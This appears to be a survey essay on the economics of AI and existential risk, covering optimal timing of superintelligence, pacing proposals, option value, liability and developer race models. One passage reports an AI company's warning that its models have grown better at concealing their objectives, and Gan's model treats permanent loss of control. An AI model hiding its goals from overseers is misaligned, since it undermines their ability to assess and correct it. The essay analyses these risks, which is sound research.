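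Participants in an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), considered how large the two kinds of risk might be. One used Ord's estimates, which put the chance of existential catastrophe from human causes at about 19 percent over the next century. Most of that risk comes from technologies that do not exist yet, so halting growth immediately might cut it to between 0.3 and 4 percent. Another replied that today's hazard rate may be far below the century's average. If it is 1 percent a century, and comes mostly from existing weapons and an unstable climate, a halt might reduce it only to 0.8 percent.

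These two views are compatible, and together they support a temporary delay better than either permanent stagnation or acceleration. At a risk of 0.8 percent a century, waiting 50 years would add only about 0.4 percent to the risk of catastrophe. Waiting forever would make catastrophe certain, but the risk would take about 8,700 years to reach 50 percent. If new technologies bring most of the danger, a 50-year delay is worthwhile even if it makes them only slightly safer. But the delay achieves nothing if the technologies are just as dangerous when it ends.

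### Bostrom's two answers

The best length of a delay also depends on whose lives count. Nick Bostrom has reached nearly opposite conclusions by answering that question in two ways. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he writes that even very long delays can be best from that earlier point of view if they lower existential risk. For example, if humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of that time, the same expected loss as a 1 percent chance of extinction.

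The 2026 paper counts only people who are alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and Bostrom hopes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would cure disease and ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they would face the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

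(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

so the cutoff is about 97 percent. It depends heavily on the promised cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

When waiting is possible, the case for it depends on whether safety research reduces the danger faster than people die of other causes. As a simplified example that ignores the value of life before the launch, suppose launching now has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, this risk falls continuously at a rate of 20 percent a year, and 2.5 percent of people die each year. Waiting a year is then better than launching now. It lowers the risk from the launch by about 4 percentage points (a fifth of 20), while deaths before the launch offset only about 2 points of that gain, because 2.5 percent of people would die that year and 80 percent of those would have survived an immediate launch.

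As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it. Waiting stops paying when the two sides are equal, at a risk of

p = m / (m + r) = 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.20) ≈ 11 percent

where m is yearly mortality and r is the rate at which the risk falls. It takes about 2.9 years to get there.

The same calculation, with the same facts about AI, gives a very different answer if the aim is humanity's long-run survival. Ordinary deaths no longer count, and the downside of waiting is the chance of an existential catastrophe from some other cause. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, waiting is better until the risk from AI falls to about 0.5 percent, which takes more than 18 years.

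Bostrom's full formula includes the years people live before the launch:

t = (1/r) · ln[ p₀ · (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and m₀ and m₁ are yearly mortality before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm is negative, it is best to launch at once. The formula gives these waiting times in years:

| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 20% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
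|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

The best wait is longest when the initial risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and if it is very slow, waiting may not be worth the deaths in the meantime. Launching at the best date can still be extremely dangerous. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best date is 8.8 years away, when there is still a 32 percent chance that everyone dies.

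Other assumptions can move that date considerably. If people discount future years of life by 3 percent a year, the best wait rises from 8.8 to about 15 years, because centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the wait falls to about 6 years. Progress in ordinary medicine favours a longer wait. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 20 percent a year, halving ordinary mortality lengthens the best wait from 3.2 to 6.2 years. Investment in treatments for ageing could therefore make delaying AI less harmful.

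Bostrom also argues that waiting is more valuable at some times than at others. Before superintelligence is possible, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have a superintelligent system, they can test it directly and use it to help with safety work, so he expects rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then slower gains. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

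### Objections to counting only the living

Bostrom presents his paper as an analysis from one moral standpoint and says it does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this disclaimer inadequate, given how policymakers might use the results. His first complaint is that the paper leaves out future generations. Many people care about what happens after they die, so a calculation that ignores this does not capture even the preferences of the living.

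He also doubts that ordinary people would accept gambles of this size for themselves. Most would probably not take a 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent chance of dying in 2030 in order to live to 1,000. Bostrom does include a version of his model in which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, and it favours somewhat longer waits. But he bases the size of that effect on studies of ordinary health choices, which may be a poor guide to a gamble with everyone's life.

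Häggström's third objection is that most people would have no say in the launch of superintelligence, whereas a patient can refuse risky surgery. He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This would still expose a minority to a risk they had rejected. If the majority refused, it would impose a delay on people who may die waiting. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch.

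Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, the simple model would allow 97 percent of people to die now so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years. Hardly anyone would accept this, and a 97 percent chance of extinction seems even worse to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations.

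A defender of the model could say that the two cases differ in fairness, because when everyone faces the same risk, nobody has to die for somebody else's benefit. This is a good reason to treat the cases differently, but the calculation doesn't include fairness. The 97 percent figure is therefore a result about life expectancy, and it cannot show that such a risk would be acceptable.

### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

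In 2026, several groups proposed slowing AI to give safety research time to catch up. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that slower progress could give safety work another year or two.

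Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading laboratories and let the government block dangerous training. Laboratories would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

The AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI may develop, has offered four options, which Gan describes:

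- A temporary pause in improving the most capable models, with all computing power going to customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent.
- A lag, for example of nine months, before a company may use its newest models for AI research.
- A cap on the existential risk that each company may create, for example 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

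David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", suggesting that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). Other critics object to much longer halts. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who sees at least a 50 percent chance that within a century without AI "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela". Spread evenly over the century, that is a hazard rate of about 0.7 percent a year. Even if that whole risk were of extinction, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by one percentage point.

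Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a badly designed pause could make the danger worse. If the pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it matters. Research may move into military programmes or to less careful countries, and a temporary measure may become permanent. Computer hardware may also keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own head start, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

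A pause also has to make the technology safer. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, treats restraint as one of three things that safe development needs, along with safety progress and the ability to evaluate risk.

### What a year of safety research might buy

Gan models how restraint and safety research might work together. His scenario starts when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when the models are strongest and improving fastest. Half of the danger is state risk and half is transition risk.

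The hazard rate in the model is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best model and Ḟ is how fast that capability is rising. The first term in the brackets is state risk, the second is transition risk, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. If S rises by about 0.7, the hazard rate halves.

Under the rule Gan calls learn-then-replay, a laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research for the first year. It then follows the original path of development, one year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent. The other 87.5 percent goes to safety research until the process ends at month 30.

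The chance of catastrophe under this rule is 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The short-run loss is severe, because they receive no services for the first 30 months. If safety research is more productive, a version of the rule with 7.5 months of learning at the start has the same 8 percent risk, and customers lose only 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

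These numbers follow from a set of judgments, and Gan says explicitly that they are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the view that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40 percent all come from the AI Futures Project. Gan models that regime as a year's pause and calculates that, to achieve this cut, a month of safety research at the usual share of computing power would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. Nobody has measured this productivity. The 8 percent result allows for research that is only 69 percent as productive, but below 57 percent, no rule could meet both the model's limit on monthly risk and its limit of one year's delay.

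If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the lag by 16.8, because both prolong exposure to dangerous models. A year's pause at the start would still lower the chance by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory then passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. That benefit would shrink or disappear if rushing made each step riskier.

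Gan's results also seem to conflict with Bostrom's advice to pause late. In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a year of safety research is at the start, because what researchers learn protects every later model. If stronger models made the research three times as productive, and half of the early knowledge became useless, the best time to start would be month 9. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether safety methods developed on today's models will work on much stronger ones.

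### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, is the main argument for redirecting investment instead of reducing it. Suppose a new biological weapon becomes possible in 10 years and a defence against it in 15, with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year in between. The chance of catastrophe over the five-year gap is 4.9 percent. Doubling the speed of all research halves the gap and cuts the chance to 2.5 percent. Bringing only the defence forward by five years, or delaying only the weapon by five years, closes the gap.

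Although their main result favours general growth, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this point. They write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the danger from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down research as a whole. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly suggests that if the danger from AI will peak very high, it may be better to raise the share of resources that goes to safety than to speed through the peak.

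Some of this redirection may happen without special effort. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy discusses two models in which inventors can work on either ordinary or safety technology. He concludes that societies tend to put more weight on safety over time. However, AI may advance faster than this gradual shift.

For an AI laboratory, the effect of redirection depends on where the resources come from. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power for safety research from 5 to 25 percent speeds up learning by about 62 percent. The gain is far less than fivefold because extra computing power has diminishing returns and some learning requires none. If those 20 percentage points come from capability research, that research slows by about 23 percent, so redirecting investment is also a form of pacing. If they come from computing power that serves customers,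 capability research continues at full speed. Taking them from customers reduces services today, but it would not add to the danger even if the safety research proved useless.

Regulators would also have to check that the money or computing power went to safety. Outsiders can detect large amounts of computing power and distinguish training a model from running it for customers. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, because the same experiment may serve both purposes. The AI Futures Project's version of the minimum shares counts only published safety research, which would at least let other scientists judge whether the work is about safety.

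## Learning models: how fast to go when the harm is unknown

The planners in the previous models know how dangerous the technology is. Real societies usually have to decide before they know whether a new technology is dangerous at all, and they learn more as time passes or as people use it. Waiting can then have option value even if it doesn't make the technology safer.

### The value of keeping the choice open

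Economists first worked this out for wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a society that can develop a tract of land now, or later when it knows more about the land's value, but can't undo the development. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

The reasoning carries over to a technology that nobody can withdraw once it is in use. Suppose it would bring a benefit of $10 billion this year. From next year on it will bring another $100 billion if it is good, or cost $200 billion if it is disastrous, and the chance that it is disastrous is 10 percent. Everyone will find out next year which it is, whether or not anyone has adopted it. In billions of dollars, the expected values are:

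Adopt now: 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80

Wait a year, then adopt only if it is good: 0.9 × 100 = 90

Waiting is better than adopting now, even though adopting now has an expected gain of $80 billion. Waiting gives up $10 billion for certain but avoids an expected loss of $20 billion. With these payoffs, waiting is better whenever the chance of disaster is above 5 percent. If the society had to adopt now or never, it should adopt if the chance of disaster is no higher than about 37 percent.

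The advantage of waiting comes entirely from what the society learns. If it learned nothing, it would face the same gamble next year without this year's $10 billion, so waiting would be worth only $70 billion instead of $90 billion. The $20 billion difference is the option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes it as the value of information to someone who has kept the choice open, and proves that it equals the value a firm gets from being able to postpone building a factory. The option value doesn't depend on risk aversion, and the planner in the example isn't risk-averse.

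Either of two changes to the example would make adopting now the better choice. If people could abandon the technology as soon as it turned out to be disastrous, adopting now would be worth $100 billion. If they could find out whether it was disastrous only by using it, they would learn nothing by waiting, and waiting would again be worth $70 billion, against $80 billion for adopting now. The models below differ mainly in which of these conditions they assume holds for AI.

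The original result covers all-or-nothing choices, but societies usually adopt a technology gradually. Several economists concluded that the case for caution often fails when the choice is gradual. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the case for caution holds widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, one exception arises when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

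### When time alone reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this idea to a technology that, like AI, can spread through the whole economy. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and they suffer damage every year from then on.

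Society starts with a belief, μ, about the chance that a disaster is coming. Every year without one lowers μ. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, and if a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. If none occurs, μ falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40.

A sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μ · λ · η · K

where Q_N − Q_O is the extra output from the new technology this year. On the other side, λ is the yearly chance that the disaster arrives if one is coming, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and K is the total loss from being stuck. At the start, μ · λ · η is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent a year. That is small, but K is large because the damage never stops.

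The least dangerous sectors should switch first, and the others should follow as society becomes more confident. In the example, a disaster would do damage worth between one and five times a sector's output, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. The formula gives these shares of sectors that should have switched, provided that no disaster has happened:

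| Years since the start | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The better technology should spread more slowly after the first couple of decades. This follows from the assumption that damage grows with the technology's power, as it might if people used AI to produce disinformation. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a net loss of $1 a year that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about $71. If the loss grows by 3.8 percent a year, its present value is $500. The benefits grow too, but most of them lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses little of their total value.

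The result is sensitive to two assumptions. The second growth rate is very close to the discount rate, which makes the distant future count for a great deal, and a sector stuck with the technology never finds a way to limit the damage. In an extension in their *Online Appendix*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that the damage stays the same size however good the technology becomes. Faster improvement then justifies faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker at both growth rates. They think most of the dangers people fear from AI would grow with its abilities, which seems right for cyberattacks but less clear for harms such as students no longer learning to write.

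Private firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one example, a firm counts only the square root of the damage to society, so damage worth four times a sector's output counts as twice its output. With the slower technology, such a sector should wait about 40 years, but its firms would switch after about 29. Firms may also switch in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that greatly harms democracy, and so adopt the technology early in the sector that should wait longest.

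A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know each sector's damage. A single tax rate can slow adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until society is more confident and leaving the others free to adopt it. For an investor, this would mean funding some uses now and postponing others.

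### When only use reveals the danger

In that model, people learn at the same rate even if nobody uses the technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, holds nearly the opposite view of AI's risks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes an interview in which he said that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, works out when this is a good argument. His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses the technology, so only full adoption is certain to reveal the harm.

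Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each period, a harmful technology also does damage of 100 in each, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Without any learning, society should adopt if the chance of harm is below 10 percent. If it can learn through use and reverse its decision, the cutoff rises to

(1 + 0.9) × 10 / (100 + 0.9 × 10) ≈ 17 percent

because the first period is also an experiment. At a 15 percent chance of harm, society should expect to lose in the first period and should adopt anyway, in order to find out whether it can safely continue.

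If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from using the technology moves planners towards partial adoption. At an 8 percent chance of harm, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt fully, but one who can learn through use should adopt at about 65 percent of full scale and keep the rest of the economy out of danger. At 11 percent, the first planner would not adopt at all, while the second should adopt at about 44 percent. Above about 12 percent, even partial adoption isn't worth the risk.

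Gans compares these cases with ones in which researchers can discover the harm in a laboratory. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the case for adoption in the first period:

| | Harm shows only in use | Harm shows in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| People can reverse adoption | Faster | No change |
| People can't reverse adoption | Slower for optimists, faster for mild pessimists | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

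Here an optimist is someone who would adopt the technology even without learning more. Altman's argument therefore works best when people can withdraw a product quickly. It can also justify a limited trial, but not full release, of an irreversible technology that society would otherwise narrowly reject.

The column that applies to AI depends on the harm. Laboratory tests work well for many physical products, including drugs. They are less informative when the harm depends on how millions of people respond. Gans's example is a social media algorithm that looks harmless at first but later changes people's behaviour. He is mainly concerned with misinformation, job losses and cybersecurity. For those harms, investment can also make learning safer, for example by supporting alternative designs that society can switch to if the dominant one proves harmful.

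### An adjustable speed limit

People will probably learn about AI both by using it and by waiting, but a regulator won't know how much they will learn from each or what the companies have already discovered. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that works reasonably well without this knowledge. In their model, a company decides each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The company learns at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

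They recommend a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level of technology she would choose if she were in control, and revises it as new information arrives. For example, she might let a laboratory double its computing power this year and decide next year whether to allow another doubling.

The cap guarantees that society does at least as well, on average, as if the regulator ran the technology herself. No other rule can guarantee more, since the company may turn out to know nothing that she doesn't. If the company knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap. A company that is more willing to take risks than society is would do this only for a good reason, such as worrying test results or the hope of learning more before an irreversible step, and in either case going slower is good for society too.

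A cap is also more credible than rules that combine limits with taxes or payments. Under the model's assumptions, of all the rules that provide this guarantee, a cap is the only one the regulator will never have a reason to abandon halfway through, so companies can expect her to keep to it.

The guarantee holds only on average over what the regulator believes possible, so it doesn't rule out disaster. If her beliefs are badly wrong, the cap will be in the wrong place. The argument also assumes that the company is too bold. If a company were more cautious than society, perhaps because it feared lawsuits, its slow pace wouldn't mean that going slowly was best. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say how high the cap should be. They think the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because people have since learned a great deal from more powerful systems without significant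 harm.

### Why a tax on harm may fail

Economists' usual remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. Guerreiro and colleagues show why this can fail when developers and the public disagree about the danger. Suppose an AI model would earn its developer $5 billion but might cause $100 billion of damage. The public puts the chance of that damage at 10 percent, which makes the expected damage $10 billion, so the developer shouldn't release the model. But a developer who puts the chance at 1 percent expects to pay only $1 billion and will release it.

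The government could instead charge a fee in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. In the model, the right fee also depends on what the developer believes, because a developer who underestimates the danger needs a stronger deterrent. Developers would then have a reason to exaggerate their worries to pay less. Bankruptcy further weakens damages charged after the harm occurs. If a company causes $100 billion in harm but can pay at most $5 billion, it has no financial reason to care about the other $95 billion.

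Their alternative is approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the model to everyone or must test it on a limited number of users. After a test, she either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. She doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because the limit is the same for every developer. Financial regulators in more than 50 places already use a version of this. In April 2026, Anthropic took a similar approach with its Claude Mythos model, giving access to a restricted group to learn about the risks before a wider release.

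Damages still work well when developers understand the risks better than regulators do, the two broadly agree about those risks, and courts can trace the harm and collect the money. These conditions are plausible for a faulty product that injures its buyers, but much less so for a catastrophe.

Limited testing also depends on being able to withdraw the product. If release is irreversible, the two-stage rule becomes a single decision, based on the available evidence, to allow or forbid the technology.

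### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these models start with a number for the chance of disaster. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks what happens when we can't estimate that number from experience. We can learn a lot about common events from records but very little about extreme ones, so a careful forecaster has to allow for the possibility that extremes are more likely than they seem. This gives the forecaster's probability distribution a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases.

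What Weitzman calls the dismal theorem combines a fat tail with risk aversion. With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. Suppose the chances of these two disasters are 1 percent and 0.1 percent, and that the pattern continues. Their contributions to the expected value of an extra dollar are

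1% × 100 = 1, then 0.1% × 10,000 = 10, then 0.01% × 1,000,000 = 100

and so on without limit. Each disaster is less likely than the one before but matters more. Taken literally, this means that people should give up almost anything today to have slightly more in the worst cases.

Weitzman avoids the infinity by assuming a minimum level of consumption below which everyone dies, and by placing a finite value on survival. The share of consumption people should give up to remove a risk of extinction then depends heavily on that value. With γ = 2 and a 0.5 percent chance of extinction, the formula gives 83 percent if survival is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption, and 33 percent if it is worth 100 times.

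Nordhaus (2010) replies that the theorem holds only under limited conditions about uncertainty and risk aversion. Jones's models, for instance, assign death a value of zero and make the loss from extinction finite, so the infinity never arises. Weitzman (2011) answers critics that he is far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. This defence is reasonable because, even without the infinity, a cost-benefit analysis of extinction can depend mostly on a probability and a value of survival that nobody can measure.

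Weitzman calls his result a "generalized precautionary principle". The precautionary principle has weaker and stronger versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development says only that governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions would forbid a technology until its developers had shown it to be safe.

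The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because forgoing a technology also carries risks. Closing nuclear power stations may mean burning more coal, and delaying a medical technology may let people die whom it would have saved. A rule against taking any serious risk would forbid both using the technology and forgoing it. Weitzman raises a similar problem when he asks how the worst outcomes of climate change compare with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. He also wonders whether his own principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally".

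One reply is to limit the principle to catastrophes, and Sunstein has defended a narrower version like this. Another is that a society that delays a useful technology can usually adopt it later, though too late for the people who died in the meantime, whereas no society recovers from extinction. This second reply is the option-value argument again, and it has the same limits. It favours waiting if people will learn something, and it loses its force if the technology could prevent an extinction that might happen first.

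Weitzman's own answer is to judge each danger by how much people already know about it. In 2009, he thought genetically modified crops much less worrying than climate change, partly because countless mutations have already occurred in nature and few became dominant. By contrast, the rapid release of greenhouse gases had no comparable precedent. He listed runaway computer systems among other possible catastrophes but did not examine them. By his standard, AI more capable than any person looks more like climate change than modified crops, because nobody has experience with it.

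### When the first bad outcome is also the last

These models assume that people survive to use what they learn, so the models don't work if the harm discovered is human extinction. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the economy continues after the disaster, and the sectors that can switch back do so. In Gans's, society discovers the harm in the first period and avoids it in the second.

This removes most of the argument for learning through use, since full adoption would reveal an extinction risk only by causing extinction. It also weakens the argument for waiting. If nothing short of extinction could show whether the technology was lethal, waiting ten years would leave people with the same gamble and ten fewer years of benefits. The choice would again be the one-time gamble in Jones's models.

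The argument for learning therefore depends on warnings that people can survive, such as the results of a test. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a technology is lethal. Testing a lethal technology has a 10 percent chance of starting the catastrophe, and if it doesn't, the test detects the danger 60 percent of the time. The test then carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, and there is a 3.6 percent chance that the technology is lethal and the test misses it. Testing first therefore carries a total risk of 4.6 percent, compared with 10 percent for adopting the technology without a test.

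The test may still not be good enough. In Jones's model with γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the planner would refuse the untested technology and barely accept the tested one. If the test detected only half of lethal technologies, the planner would refuse even to run it. Tests could easily be that poor, because some dangers may appear only at a scale nobody has tried or, as Koh and Sanguanmoo note, only after enough time has passed.

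## Race models and divestment studies: does one party's restraint lower the risk?

A technology can be too dangerous for society and still be a good investment, because its developers keep much of the gain and bear little of the harm. Limited liability widens this gap. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but courts generally can't take their homes or savings to pay for damage the company does.

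Suppose an AI company worth $20 billion is considering a project that has a 99 percent chance of working. Success would bring the company $10 billion in profit and its customers $20 billion in benefits. Failure would do $10 trillion of damage and bankrupt the company. In billions of dollars, the expected values are:

Society: 0.99 × 30 − 0.01 × 10,000 ≈ −70

Shareholders: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7

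If the shareholders had to pay for all the damage, they would expect to lose about $90 billion and would turn the project down. Limited liability also gives them little reason to make the project safer, because removing the 1 percent risk would be worth about $100 billion to society but only $300 million to them. Governments sometimes cap liability further, as the United States does for nuclear accidents.

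*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. A company that uses them compares the cost of checking their work with the liability it faces. If that liability is small, the company profits more by releasing many unmonitored agents and leaving the public with the risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic's share-offering documents of October 2026 describe such a risk to shareholders. Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors in them, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that it could lose track of its own operations because its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research. Anthropic adds that the models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they are safe "may decline". According to Ortutay, it also expects that a serious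 incident with another company's AI could affect its business.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for including little about risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus. Securities law largely explains the omission, because it requires companies to disclose what could hurt their investors. The filing therefore lists both the end of humanity and the loss of key staff as risks to investors.

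### How a race makes developers cut safety

Competition gives developers another reason to take risks, because a cautious company may lose to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presented the first formal model of this in AI. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

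How far the teams cut safety depends on their enmity, e. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. It also depends on how much skill matters. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so when μ is large, a team gains little by cutting corners. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the n teams settle on

s = μ / (e · n)

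or on full safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. With half as much enmity, two teams would take full precautions.

Under this much ignorance, any team that drops out makes the race safer. When everyone knows how capable everyone else is, it depends on who drops out. The leading team always wins and can afford a level of safety equal to its lead over the second team, divided by e. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and e = 1:

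| Who withdraws | Leader's margin | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.4 | 60% |
| The strongest team | 0.1 | 90% |
| The second team | 0.5 | 50% |
| The weakest team | 0.4 | 60% |

If the strongest team leaves the race, the result is harmful because the two remaining rivals are closely matched, but if the weakest team leaves, nothing changes because the leader was never worried about that team.

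Having fewer teams can also increase the danger if each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. This happens only when capability matters much more than cutting corners. Otherwise, extra teams increase the danger even when teams know only their own capability.

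*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each spends a larger share on speed. Past a critical number, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the winner.

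Suppose AGI would earn the winner 10, but has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100. Winning is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −20. It does better by joining, since it might win. Dziuda makes this argument in a UChicago Harris article (2026) and suggests that it may help explain why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe while investing billions.

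Whether cutting AI funding across the board makes AGI safer depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Above the critical number, it also makes AGI more dangerous, so a cut would both delay AGI and make it safer. Below it, firms spend enough of the extra money on safety to make AGI less dangerous, so a cut would delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

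### Whether rivals slow down too

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too. In practice, this depends on what rivals can see and what they stand to gain.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop developing a technology for good. All the danger is transition risk, so it ends when both have stopped. A firm keeps going as long as further progress raises its profits faster than it adds risk of disaster. Part of that profit comes from taking the other firm's customers, so two close rivals go further than one firm would alone.

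In one of their numerical examples, the hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and rises as the technology advances. (The model's unit of time is arbitrary; years make the numbers easier to follow.) Two evenly matched firms keep developing it for about 3.5 years, by which time the chance of disaster has reached 78 percent. If one firm never enters, the other stops after about 1.9 years, when the chance has reached 44 percent. These hazards are far higher than most people would assume for AI, but the example shows that when one firm stays out, the danger can fall substantially and still remain large.

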